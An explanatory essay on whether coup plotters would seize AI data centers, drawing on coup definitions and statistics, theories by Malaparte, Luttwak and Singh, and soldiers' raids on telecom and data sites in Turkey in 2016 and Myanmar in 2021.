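# Physical seizure of data centers and AI systems in coups

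## What counts as a coup, and what does an AI data center contain?

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the people who govern. Plotters have usually sent troops to places like the ruler's palace and the national broadcaster. An AI data center is a building or campus that holds the chips, power supply, cooling and network links that companies and governments use to make and run AI systems. As states come to rely on these sites, it becomes important to know whether plotters would want to seize one and what a ruler would do to stop them. No known coup has aimed at an AI data center, so the evidence has to come from past coups, cases where soldiers took over communication networks, and what is known about who controls AI systems.

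### Coups and the events people confuse with them

The definition above follows the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), they compared how 14 earlier studies had identified coups and found that many included other kinds of upheaval. Their own definition is deliberately narrow, and most of its terms exclude some kind of event.

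A coup has to target the chief executive. Nepalese police officers who revolted over bad food rations never challenged the prime minister, so Powell and Thyne call their revolt a mutiny. Argentina's military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign in 1959, but Frondizi stayed in office, and this does not count as a coup either.

The people who carry out a coup must come from inside the state. This separates a coup from a revolution or a civil war, in which large parts of the population take part without any tie to the government. Mass protests in South Korea led President Rhee to resign in 1960, but this was not a coup because nobody within the government had tried to seize power. The rule also excludes foreign invasions, such as the one in which Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979. The overthrow of Iran's Prime Minister Mosaddeq in 1953 was a coup because Iranians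 carried it out, even though they would probably have failed without the CIA. Civilians inside the government can also start a coup. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted one in 1962 but failed when he could not win support across the military.

A coup attempt has to be illegal and visible. A Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008, but this broke no law, so it doesn't count. Plots and rumors don't count either, because they are hard to verify and governments have a motive to invent them to justify repression. Bloodshed is not required, and most coup attempts have involved none.

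An executive coup, also called a self-coup, is a seizure of power by a leader already in office who removes the checks on that office. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list of candidate coups because nobody was trying to unseat the executive. In one of them, the Syrian premier Khaled el-Azm took office in 1962 with a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament and then sought powers beyond the constitution. The distinction matters for data centers because a leader who stages an executive coup already commands many of the instruments of government that other plotters would have to capture.

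A recent case in Niger shows how the definition works. On 28 and 29 August 2026, soldiers took the international airport in the capital, Niamey, and Air Base 101, where the Russian force Africa Corps is stationed. They then tried to breach the perimeter of the presidential palace. Premium Times, in *Niger* (2026), reported that loyal forces defeated them after several hours of fighting. The soldiers also moved toward the national broadcaster, according to *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report. The authorities called the episode a mutiny. Powell and Thyne provisionally recorded it as a coup attempt, and the move against the palace supports that classification.

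The attack in Niger counts as a coup attempt even though its target, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, had himself taken power in a coup in 2023. The definition requires only that the target be the sitting executive, whether or not he has a right to the office. Plotters don't have to be generals either. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), by the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou, points to the alleged role of junior officers and frontline soldiers, who bear the burden of a long insurgency but have little say in how the army fights it. Niger's government accused France of leading a network behind the attack, which France dismissed as "pure fiction". Even if the accusation were true, foreign backing for Nigerien soldiers would not turn their attempt into an invasion.

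### How often coups happen, and how often they succeed

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. They call an attempt successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They admit this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it settles awkward cases. The Soviet officials who pushed Mikhail Gorbachev aside in August 1991 lasted three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. More than two-thirds of the attempts took place in Africa and the Americas, and only 12 attempts took place in Europe.

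Coup attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Twelve coups succeeded in 1963 and another twelve in 1966. Attempts fell from about a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year after 2010, according to *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, an essay from the Institute for Advanced Study. Between 2015 and 2020, no year had more than two successful coups.

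The number then rose again, with five successful coups in 2021, the most in any year since 1999, according to Axios's *Coups are making a comeback*, which drew on Powell and Thyne's research. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) describes three attempts within eight weeks late that year. Soldiers removed the presidents of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, but in Benin the presidential guard and regional partners stopped soldiers from taking power. In an analysis carried by allAfrica that December, Ben Hammou and Powell counted 11 successful coups and five failed ones in Africa since 2020, a success rate of nearly 70 percent, though 16 cases from one continent are too few to show that coups in general have become easier.

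*Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports more than 490 coup attempts between 1950 and July 2026. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses Powell and Thyne's data, puts the number of successful coups from 1950 to 2024 at 245, so the share that succeeded is still about half. These totals will change, because Powell and Thyne announced larger updates and substantial revisions when they added the Niger attempt in August 2026.

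A second data set, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, gives much higher numbers. It lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The total is higher partly because it includes conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne exclude, and partly because the data set starts earlier and defines coups differently. Excluding conspiracies, about 54 percent of the Cline Center's coups succeeded. Although the two counts differ by hundreds of cases, both show that plotters who make an open move succeed about half the time. The reasons some succeed and others fail bear directly on which buildings plotters choose to occupy.

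### Inside an AI data center

From outside, a large AI data center looks like a group of very big warehouses with an electrical substation and rows of cooling equipment. One example is the site in Abilene, Texas, used by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the finished campus will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and occupy a plot larger than 450 soccer fields. It will cost about $32 billion and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

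An AI data center runs AI systems on chips, most of which are graphics processing units, or GPUs, that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. According to Epoch AI, Google uses chips of its own design called TPUs and Amazon uses its Trainium chips, while Meta, Microsoft and xAI mostly buy from Nvidia. Technicians mount the chips in servers, which also contain ordinary processors, memory and storage. Switches connect the servers to one another, and a smaller set of computers, the management nodes, monitors the others and assigns them work. Epoch AI's breakdown of electricity use treats this equipment as nested layers, with lighting, cooling and electrical losses as the outermost layer.

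Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site that loses its cooling must soon shut down. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to the power the computers draw. Individual sites range from under 50 megawatts, enough for a small city, to more than 1,000. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's data have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, of which they use 60 to 80 percent on average. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts.

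Sites on this scale are few and growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that 13 large American sites held about 15 percent of the AI computing power, or compute, delivered to customers worldwide as of late 2025. A country's national compute is the compute its government and economy depend on, regardless of where it is or who owns it. For many countries, much of it is abroad.

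An AI data center relies on two kinds of network link. Short, very fast connections inside the site let thousands of chips work on one problem. Fiber-optic lines to the outside carry requests in and answers out, as well as instructions from the people who run the site.

### Models, training and inference

All this equipment produces and runs AI models. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers stored as files. Training sets those numbers. A language model's weights start out random. The computers feed the model a stretch of text, have it predict what comes next, and measure how far off the prediction was. They then work out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and adjust each one a little. They repeat this with more text, over trillions of words. Later stages of training use people's ratings or automatically checked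 tasks in place of raw text, but they change the weights in much the same way.

During training, each group of chips works on its own share of the data or of the model, and all of them have to exchange results before the next adjustment to the weights. This is why companies put so many chips in one place. Some have spread a single training run over several sites, but that takes very fast links between them. The software also saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, so that a crash erases hours of work instead of months.

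Inference means running the finished model. A server loads the model's weights into its chips' memory and uses them to calculate a reply to a user's question, without changing the weights. One copy of even a large model fits on a single server or a small group of servers, and each copy can answer independently of the others. An operator serving millions of people therefore runs many copies and sends each request to one with spare capacity.

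A model can run at several sites at once because its files can be copied. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one storage drive. If one site goes offline, the others can keep serving users, provided that the operator has already placed copies there and those sites have enough free chips to take on the extra load. The second condition is harder to meet because chips and power are scarce.

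### Who runs the site

The operator is the company or agency whose staff run a data center and its software. It need not own the building, and the model on the servers may belong to another company. The staff on the premises are mostly guards and the technicians who replace failed parts and monitor the power and cooling.

Controlling what the computers run requires administrator access, meaning the passwords, keys and permissions that let a person start and stop programs, open files, and grant or withdraw other people's access. Administrators normally work over the network and can change what a server runs from another city or country. A technician in the data center may be able to remove a server from its rack without being able to log in to it.

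## Why have plotters seized palaces, radio stations and oil installations?

Plotters rarely have enough troops to hold a whole capital, so they have to choose a handful of places to seize in the first hours. Writers on coups mostly agree on which places matter but disagree on why. The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte believed that whoever holds a state's power plants, railways and telephone exchanges holds the state. Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, sees a coup as a fast operation to neutralize the people who could stop it. The political scientist Naunihal Singh thinks buildings matter mainly because of what their capture leads other officers to believe. An AI data center would be an obvious target if Malaparte is right, but much less obvious if Singh is.

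### Malaparte and the technical services

Malaparte's 1931 book on the technique of the coup d'état has a chapter on Petrograd, then the Russian capital, in October 1917. A blog reprinted the chapter in 2010 as *The Bolshevik Coup d'Etat and Trotsky's Tactics of Insurrection, 1917*. (Dates here follow the old Russian calendar, which ran 13 days behind the modern one.) Alexander Kerensky, who led the Provisional Government, could count on 20,000 men inside the city. He posted them at the Winter Palace, the ministries, the assemblies and the army's headquarters, with machine guns on the roofs and at the crossroads. Malaparte thought this was as good a defense as any European government of the day would have mounted, but that Kerensky was wrong to treat the defense of the state as a police problem.

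In Malaparte's account, Leon Trotsky, who organized the insurrection, wanted his thousand or so workers, soldiers and sailors to take the technical services instead: electricity, gas, water, the port, the railway stations, and the telephone and telegraph offices. Engineers and railway workers accompanied the armed men. The main power plant had no guard, though its manager had been asking for one for five days. When three sailors appeared, he asked whether they were the men he had requested. By the evening of 24 October, Kerensky still headed the government but had lost the railways, the power plants, the post, the State Bank and the depots of coal, petroleum and grain.

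Malaparte concluded that a small, well-trained group could overthrow any modern government by seizing its technical services. He has Trotsky say that "an insurrection does not require favorable circumstances." In his account, the Bolshevik leader Felix Dzerzhinsky wants to send the masses against the ministries, and Trotsky replies that control of the state depends on those services.

Some details in Malaparte's own story count against this lesson. Kerensky had not entirely overlooked the technical services, since he guarded the telephone and telegraph exchanges. Their capture convinced almost nobody that the government had fallen. Kerensky's supporters and rivals thought it was a series of raids on public utilities, and Lenin feared that the insurrection had failed. Delegates to the national congress of soviets, the councils of workers and soldiers, would not believe in the victory until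 Red Guards had captured the ministers. When Lenin complained about the delay in attacking the palace, Malaparte's Trotsky answered that he had first needed to be sure the garrison would not rescue the government. If the attack had to wait for that, circumstances mattered a great deal.

### Trotsky's own account

Trotsky despised Malaparte's book. In his Copenhagen lecture *In Defence Of October*, Trotsky (1932) called its dialogue between him and Lenin an invention from beginning to end, and asked why successful revolutions are so rare if a few technical recipes are enough to make one. The first complaint is serious because much of Malaparte's argument rests on the invented quotations. The second is weaker against a theory of coups, because Trotsky was talking about revolutions, in which one class takes power from another, and about half of all coup attempts succeed by Powell and Thyne's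 count. Trotsky also had a political reason to object, since a Marxist could hardly admit that a thousand men and some engineers, rather than the masses, had made the revolution.

Trotsky's longer account, *The History of the Russian Revolution*, goes through the night building by building and gives nearly the same list of targets as Malaparte. From two in the morning on 25 October, small groups occupied the railway stations, the lighting plant, the waterworks, the munition and food stores, the telephone exchange, the State Bank and the big printing plants. But Trotsky's explanation is quite different from Malaparte's. He says almost nobody resisted because most of the garrison had already changed sides.

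The committee running the insurrection appointed a veteran revolutionary named Pestkovsky to take charge of the telegraph office, for example. When he asked how he was supposed to take it, he was told that the regiment supplying its sentries was already on the Bolshevik side. The telegraph officials were hostile and none of them was a Bolshevik, but two soldiers standing by with rifles were enough to make them compromise. A company from the same regiment took the telephone exchange without a fight, although the Bolsheviks had expected it to be well fortified. About forty sailors took the State Bank, and the squad of soldiers already there did not resist.

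The decisive struggle had taken place a day earlier at the Peter and Paul fortress, which had a large arsenal. The Bolsheviks invited the men of a wavering battalion there to a meeting, where Trotsky spoke and all but thirty of them voted for his resolution. Men from the same battalion who had been guarding the Winter Palace then left their posts.

Trotsky was not a neutral historian, and he chose which messages to print, but he quotes opponents who saw things the same way. General Levitsky, who was on the losing side, reported to army headquarters during the events that the garrison had gone over to the Bolsheviks and that the government seemed to be sitting in "the capital of a hostile state". Trotsky also puts the attacking force well above Malaparte's thousand men, at a few thousand Red Guards, two or three thousand sailors and about twenty infantry companies.

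Malaparte's claims about communications are better supported. On 24 October the government cut off the Bolshevik headquarters' telephones, but an officer of the insurrection got the line restored simply by visiting the exchange. After taking the exchange the next morning, the Bolsheviks disconnected the Winter Palace and the army's headquarters. They also used the radio of the cruiser *Aurora* to tell garrisons outside the city to stop any troops coming to help Kerensky. In Trotsky's account, 21 soldiers were sent to guard the power station, but it played no comparable part. Losing its telephones did not make the Winter Palace surrender, and it fell after an assault, about a day later than the Bolsheviks had planned.

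Petrograd therefore supports a narrower claim than Malaparte's. The exchange and the radio helped a side that had already won over most of the soldiers. Because a party outside the government led the insurrection, by Powell and Thyne's definition it also looks more like a revolution in which soldiers took part than a coup.

### Luttwak and the race to neutralize opponents

In *Coup d'État*, the revised edition of a 1968 handbook, Luttwak (2016) describes a coup as a form of politics "that requires guns as an aid to persuasion". He adds that coups rarely succeed if the guns are used much, and fail completely if they turn into civil wars. Speed therefore matters, because plotters usually control a small part of the armed forces and have to finish before the rest can organize against them.

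In *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed* (2016), Luttwak argues that plotters must capture the head of the government before they take any building, and then keep mobile forces outside the plot, such as fighter squadrons, from intervening. On this view, a building matters if someone or something inside it could bring loyal forces against the plotters. The palace matters because a leader who remains free can give orders, and a telephone exchange matters because those orders pass through it.

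A failed plot in Morocco illustrates the first priority. On 16 August 1972 four air force jets fired on the airliner bringing King Hassan II home from France, reportedly on the orders of the defense minister, Mohammad Oufkir. The airliner landed safely. Jets then strafed it on the ground, killing eight people, but the king survived and loyal troops came to protect him. Other loyal troops went to the rebels' air base and arrested hundreds. Oufkir was dead by the end of the day, and a heavily annotated copy of Luttwak's book lay on his desk.

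He has also revised his view of broadcasting. In the 2016 preface he writes that plotters can no longer gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even a very small country may have a dozen stations and social media now do much of what broadcasters used to do.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's work by a historian of military revolts, presents Luttwak as the main proponent of the idea that coups are battles. Singh rejects that idea. Both sides in a coup belong to the same country and hope to govern it afterward, so they avoid using all the force they have. Once one side starts losing, it usually surrenders or runs. This is a good objection to the view that the better-armed side simply wins, but it is weaker against Luttwak, who also expects most soldiers not to fire. Singh goes further than Luttwak in explaining how the persuasion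 happens.

### Singh and the coordination game

Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to choose. Drivers can keep left or right, for example, as long as they all choose the same side. An officer outside the plot could lose his career or his life by backing the losing side, and if the army splits evenly, his soldiers may end up fighting a civil war. He therefore has a strong reason to join whichever side he expects most other officers to join.

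A small example with invented numbers makes the logic clearer. Suppose an officer values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | +10 | −70 |
| He stays loyal | −20 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance of success as he sees it. Joining is worth 10*p* − 70(1 − *p*) to him on average, which simplifies to 80*p* − 70. Staying loyal is worth −20*p*. Joining is better when 80*p* − 70 is greater than −20*p*, which is true when *p* is above 70 percent.

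If the officer thinks the coup has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, joining is worth −30 and staying loyal −10, so he stays loyal. Then he hears a general announce on national radio that the army has taken power, and his estimate rises to 80 percent, although no unit has moved and the plotters have no more tanks than before. Joining is now worth −6 and staying loyal −16, so he joins to avoid being on the losing side. Both values are still negative because he would have preferred no coup at all.

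Other officers have heard the same broadcast. If enough of them change their minds, the coup becomes likely to succeed even if the general was bluffing. Singh said in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, an interview from the days after the Turkish attempt, that plotters usually claim to be in control before they are, to create "self-fulfilling expectations".

Each officer is guessing about the others, so it matters that the message is public. A commander can learn what the plotters want from a telephone call, but from a national broadcast he also learns what every other commander has just heard. Singh makes this point about Twitter, which he thinks spreads information quickly but privately. The need for a public message best explains why plotters cared so much about the main radio station when they could have telephoned the barracks.

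The officer's politics affect how much convincing he needs. If he sympathized with the plotters and valued their victory at +30 instead of +10, he would join once he thought the coup had about a 58 percent chance of success. If he disliked them so much that even joining a winning coup was worth −5, he would hold out until he put the chance at about 82 percent. On these numbers, an opponent would also join if he were confident enough that the coup would win.

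So what plotters say on air matters as much as getting on air. Singh thinks they waste their time dwelling on the justice of their cause, since their listeners mainly want to know who is going to win. According to *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of the book, Singh calls the alternative "making a fact", which means convincing officers that most of the army has already joined the coup. Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela failed despite widespread support, which Singh blames on a garbled message.

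### What the numbers can and cannot settle

Singh counted 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He also studied seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, conducting hundreds of hours of interviews, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Most of the Ghanaian officers told him that their political beliefs had little influence on which side they took. They said they had considered who was likely to win and how to keep their men safe. Their testimony is valuable, but officers explaining themselves years later may prefer to sound prudent rather than partisan.

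Singh's statistical evidence relies heavily on the rank of the plotters. He divides coups into those led from the top of the army, usually by generals, those led by majors and colonels in charge of fighting units, and those led by captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers. He found that the higher the leaders' rank, the better their chances of success.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a large gap of this kind in their data on 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Elite officers succeeded 76.4 percent of the time and combat officers 29 percent. These groups don't match Singh's ranks exactly, because Albrecht and colleagues looked at whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite. For example, they class Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as a combat officers' coup, even though a general took part, and his 1954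 coup as an elite coup, because by then he sat on the ruling junta.

Singh attributes the gap in success rates to credibility. When a general says the army is behind him, other officers have reason to believe it, while a captain who says the same thing may be bluffing. Sutton suggests a simpler explanation, that senior officers control more troops and weapons. Their subordinates may also just follow orders as usual, and generals close to the ruler may be better at judging when a coup is likely to work. The success rates are compatible with all of these explanations, so they cannot show by themselves that belief matters more than force.

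Singh's other main statistical finding is that the outcomes of a country's past coups help predict the outcome of the next one. He reasons that officers who remember failed coups will doubt that a new one will succeed. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz finds this unconvincing, because officers could easily blame the earlier failures on the coup leaders' incompetence.

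### Moscow in 1991 and Berlin in 1944

The best way to separate the effects of belief and force is to look at plotters who had the force and still lost. The clearest example is the Soviet officials who pushed Gorbachev aside in August 1991. Rabinowitz notes that all the top officers supported them, so they should have won easily if rank alone decided the outcome.

According to Singh's account, which Orbach summarizes, the plotters were much stronger than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. Yeltsin and his allies used misinformation to convince the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit old generals without support and that soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. The plotters themselves became almost certain that their troops would not obey. They called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterward.

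The 1991 Moscow coup attempt is strong evidence against the idea that senior officers win simply because they command more weapons. It is weaker evidence against Luttwak. The plotters isolated Gorbachev but left Yeltsin free, so Luttwak could say they failed to neutralize the opponent who mattered. That fits fairly well with an explanation based on persuasion, since Yeltsin was dangerous mainly because he could persuade people.

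The attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 is a harder test for Singh. Early that afternoon, when nobody knew whether the attack on Hitler had killed him, many officers believed the conspirators' assurances that the whole army had joined them. But the conspirators failed to take the radio stations. Late in the afternoon Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even people who had supported the plot began to desert it. So far this is what Singh would predict, because officers changed sides after a broadcast changed what they expected.

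Orbach, who has written a book on the German conspirators, thinks ideology also played a part. Both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow their generals against Hitler while he was alive. The conspirators kept insisting that they had universal support, but nobody believed them after the announcement. If they had held the radio stations, they might have cut Hitler off from the world for long enough, but Orbach thinks this would have been extremely difficult.

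He finds something similar in Japan. In February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, murdered several political and military leaders and occupied much of the area. The senior generals were divided at first, and some undecided officers began to lean toward the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Many officers regarded him as divine, so nobody important could support the rebels after that. The revolt still took three days to end because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

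The emperor's order probably worked by changing what each officer expected the others to do, as Singh could argue, but that doesn't explain why the emperor's word had this effect when a prime minister's might not have. The coordination game explains how quickly officers can change sides once they hear something they believe, but whom they believe depends on the country's politics. Orbach complains that Singh missed cases like these because his data start in 1950, and that seven of the eight coups Singh studied closely took place in Ghana.

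Even the Ghanaian cases are open to another reading. In 1967, plotters there controlled the message and created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, which Singh takes as evidence for his theory. But Rabinowitz points out that mid-ranking officers loyal to the government then arrested the plotters, and she concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging. She also suspects that legitimacy comes first, and that plotters may reach a microphone and find willing listeners only where the army has already turned against the government. Petrograd fits her suggestion well, because the Bolsheviks got the telephone exchange from a regiment that already supported them. Turkey's plotters failed in 2016 even though they held a major television station.

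Singh offers the most convincing account of why coups are usually short and involve little fighting. His critics are right that plotters who capture a transmitter still need support inside the army.

### What plotters want from a building

Plotters have seized sites mainly to persuade other units, capture leaders, keep opponents from using the sites, and gain revenue.

A broadcaster is the classic place from which to persuade other units, but seizing a building with no broadcasting equipment can also persuade them. Singh says that a parliament has no tactical value. Plotters occupy it for the same reason that an army replaces the enemy's flag with its own. Holding an airport also makes plotters appear to be in charge, because it connects the country to the outside world. Seizing a building helps persuade other officers only if they recognize the building and hear that it has fallen.

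Palaces matter mainly because of the people in them. A ruler who escapes can rally loyal troops and prove the plotters' claims false. In Spain in 1981, rebels captured the parliament with most of the country's leading politicians inside, but did not capture the king. Juan Carlos went on television in military uniform to oppose the coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it. Plotters therefore need to know whose orders the rest of the army would follow, and that person may not be the head of government.

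Denial means stopping an opponent from using a facility, whether or not the plotters can use it themselves. The Bolsheviks did this when they disconnected the Winter Palace, and modern plotters do it when they take a hostile television channel off the air. Denying a facility is easier than operating it. Soldiers can stop a telegraph office from sending messages without knowing anything about telegraphy, but they need its clerks to send their own. If the workers refuse to cooperate, the plotters can end up holding a building they cannot use. Malaparte reports that Petrograd's railway, postal and telephone workers eventually walked out, but too late to save Kerensky.

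Denying the government a service can also hurt the plotters. Blacking out a capital may silence the government, but it also cuts off the lights, telephones and broadcasts that the plotters need. This may be why the Bolsheviks guarded the Petrograd power station instead of wrecking it.

Revenue is more a motive for coups than a means of winning them. Luttwak observes that a president's salary does not exceed a colonel's by enough to justify the risk of being shot. Most of the money comes from corruption. A new ruler can take money from the central bank's foreign reserves, collect a cut of state purchases, or borrow from state banks without repaying. All of this requires control of the government, and most of it takes time.

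Seizing one place can serve several purposes. The Petrograd State Bank was a source of funds, but Trotsky says that its capture was also partly symbolic. The Bolsheviks had grown up on Marxist criticism of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government of 1871, for leaving the state bank alone, and news of the capture delighted their supporters in the workers' districts. The sailors who seized the bank also put a sentry on every telephone in the building so that nobody could call for help.

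### Oil installations

The cases here contain no example of plotters storming an oil field in the first hours of a coup, even though oil is valuable and its installations are easy to find on a map. The only oil installation in Malaparte's account of Petrograd is a fuel depot, which the government had lost along with its coal and grain. Taking a depot denies fuel to an opponent but does not bring in export income.

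Niger exports crude oil, but the soldiers who attacked there in August 2026 followed the older pattern and kept to the capital. The country's main oil fields, far to the east, were not among the reported targets.

The 1969 coup in Libya shows that plotters can gain control of oil by taking over the state, without attacking the wells. While the king was abroad, officers led by Muammar Gaddafi seized barracks, government buildings and radio stations in the main cities. Foreign companies kept pumping oil. In 1970 the new government demanded a larger share of the proceeds, and in 1971 it began to nationalize the companies' holdings.

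Plotters have practical reasons to seize the capital before the oil fields. Soldiers at a wellhead can stop production, but to earn money from the oil they need engineers, pipelines, tankers and a buyer willing to pay them. Buyers generally want a contract with a recognized government, and payment may take weeks, by which time most coups have succeeded or failed. Plotters who take the capital and win acceptance abroad can collect the money later, with the same companies and staff doing the work.

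A handful of cases cannot prove that plotters always leave oil until later. A refinery or depot near the capital could matter at once if loyal troops depended on it for fuel. Oil also matters more if a coup turns into a civil war, because a side that holds an oil field for months may find a way to sell the oil. In an ordinary coup, though, oil looks more like a prize than a means of winning. Computing power might likewise pass to new rulers if the people who run it kept working for them.

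## Have coups already reached phone networks, the internet and government computers?

Since 2016, soldiers have raided telephone companies, a satellite station and data centers during coups and coup attempts. They usually wanted to shut a service down and rarely tried to run it. None of these sites is known to have run large AI systems, but the raids show what happens when soldiers enter a building full of computers and need the staff to operate them.

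### Turkey, July 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, about 8,000 Turkish soldiers with 74 tanks and 35 aircraft tried to overthrow the government of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. These Turkish General Staff figures appear in the Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Judgment in the Application of Aydın Yavuz and Others* (2017). The judges wrote that the plotters attacked the satellite company Türksat and other organizations to stop television and internet access across the country. The plotters had apparently planned this in advance. A captain told investigators that on 10 July a general had ordered him to collect map images of sites including Türksat, the telephone company Türk Telekom and the telecommunications authority.

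The government blames followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who denied any part in the attempt. Much of the detail about the raids comes from prosecutors and from newspapers close to the government. The raids almost certainly took place, but stories about who behaved heroically that night deserve more caution.

The plotters did capture the state broadcaster, TRT, and around midnight they forced a newsreader to announce that they had taken power. But Türksat, the company that carried TRT's signal, was still working for the government. It suspended TRT's transmissions shortly after the announcement, according to a timeline from the Turkish Foreign Ministry.

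The Turkish coup plotters' own messages show that they struggled with equipment. *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (trbrtc and hasavrat, 2016) translates a chat among officers. At 21:56, one reported that his side had seized Istanbul's disaster coordination center and urgently needed air force technicians to cut its video feeds, because soldiers had tried and failed. They cut the feeds 33 minutes later. After midnight, the officers repeatedly wrote that private television stations were still broadcasting, and one suggested that tanks fire at the antennas on Çamlıca hill. The investigative group Bellingcat warned in an analysis on the European Press Prize site that the chat mostly concerned Istanbul and the nearby province of Sakarya, so it does not show what plotters in Ankara knew or could do.

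Erdoğan was on holiday when the attempt began. Soon after midnight he appeared on one of those private stations, CNN Türk, by video call from a phone, and asked his supporters to go into the streets. He had already spoken by the time soldiers took over the channel's offices, according to Middle East Transparent's *Military coup attempt failed to control information*. The soldiers forced the presenters off the air, but the channel kept streaming pictures of its empty news desk on Facebook, according to Forrester (2016), in *Turksat/CNN-Turk HQ hit in coup attempt*. It was back on air within hours.

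The government controlled the internet better than the plotters did. Early in the evening, Twitter and Facebook became almost unusable because of throttling, a deliberate slowing of traffic that the Turkish authorities often used in a crisis. At about 1:30 a.m. the government ordered the telecommunications authority to end the throttling, and mobile operators gave their customers free data. *The internet and the recent coup attempt in Turkey*, a paper from the following weeks, argues that the resulting videos of resistance demoralized the plotters, but that social media doesn't deserve all the credit because the plotters had hardly any public support to begin with.

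### The raids on Türksat, Türk Telekom and Turkcell

Soldiers reached Türksat's site near Ankara by helicopter and told the staff to switch off every channel except TRT. According to Yeni Şafak, a pro-government newspaper, the staff stalled them for an hour. When the soldiers realized this, they damaged a large satellite dish, but the broadcasts continued. Türksat (2017) also credits its staff with refusing to help. Soldiers later shot dead two employees who were driving back to the site.

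Daily Sabah's *FETÖ-linked technicians tried to cut satellite TV during coup attempt* (2016) places more emphasis on the soldiers' lack of skill. It cites unnamed sources who said that the soldiers failed to cut the broadcasts themselves and that four civilian technicians came to help them. One of the four, Salih Mehmet Dağköy, was later among the detainees who brought the case before the Constitutional Court. The two accounts are compatible, and in both the soldiers needed someone who understood the equipment.

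Soldiers also attacked Türk Telekom, which maintains much of Turkey's internet infrastructure. At 10:17 p.m. a busload of soldiers stormed its Ankara headquarters and disarmed the guards. They held some employees hostage for hours but failed to turn the systems off, according to Daily Sabah's *28 soldiers sentenced to life for FETÖ's 2016 coup bid* (2018). Other soldiers attacked the company's building in the Gayrettepe district of Istanbul. A court gave six of them life sentences and acquitted seven, according to Turkish Minute's *Life sentences handed down to 6 military members in İstanbul coup trial*.

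The plotters also went after a data center in Gebze, east of Istanbul, that belonged to Turkcell, a large mobile phone operator. A crowd blocked the entrance until the commander, Captain Abdülkadir Öz, convinced them that he opposed the coup. His troops then stormed the building to cut off communications, but found that the data center was not in operation. One defendant testified that Öz had called the raid an easy task, which they were supposed to finish within a few hours. Daily Sabah's *Teacher, former soldiers sentenced to life for FETÖ's coup attempt* (2018) reported the trial.

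Öz apparently did not know whether the computers in the building were doing anything, which is hard to tell from outside. The plotters may also not have considered that a nationwide internet cut would disrupt their own operation as well as Erdoğan's, since their officers in Istanbul were coordinating over WhatsApp.

### Myanmar, February 2021

Myanmar's army had more success when it seized power on 1 February 2021 and locked up the country's elected leaders, including Aung San Suu Kyi. Before dawn, soldiers with rifles and wire cutters raided telecom data centers in Yangon and other cities. They ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and they cut wires without knowing what the wires were for. The *New York Times* report describing the raids, carried by Deccan Herald, relied on an eyewitness and a person briefed on the events.

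Reuters' *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021) supports this account with separate evidence. Employees at three companies showed Reuters photographs of severed cables. At one data center where the staff resisted, soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors to frighten them, according to a source briefed on the raid. Reuters says the raids began at midnight, while Human Rights Myanmar says soldiers entered telecom and broadcasting offices at 3 a.m. The difference of a few hours doesn't cast much doubt on the main account.

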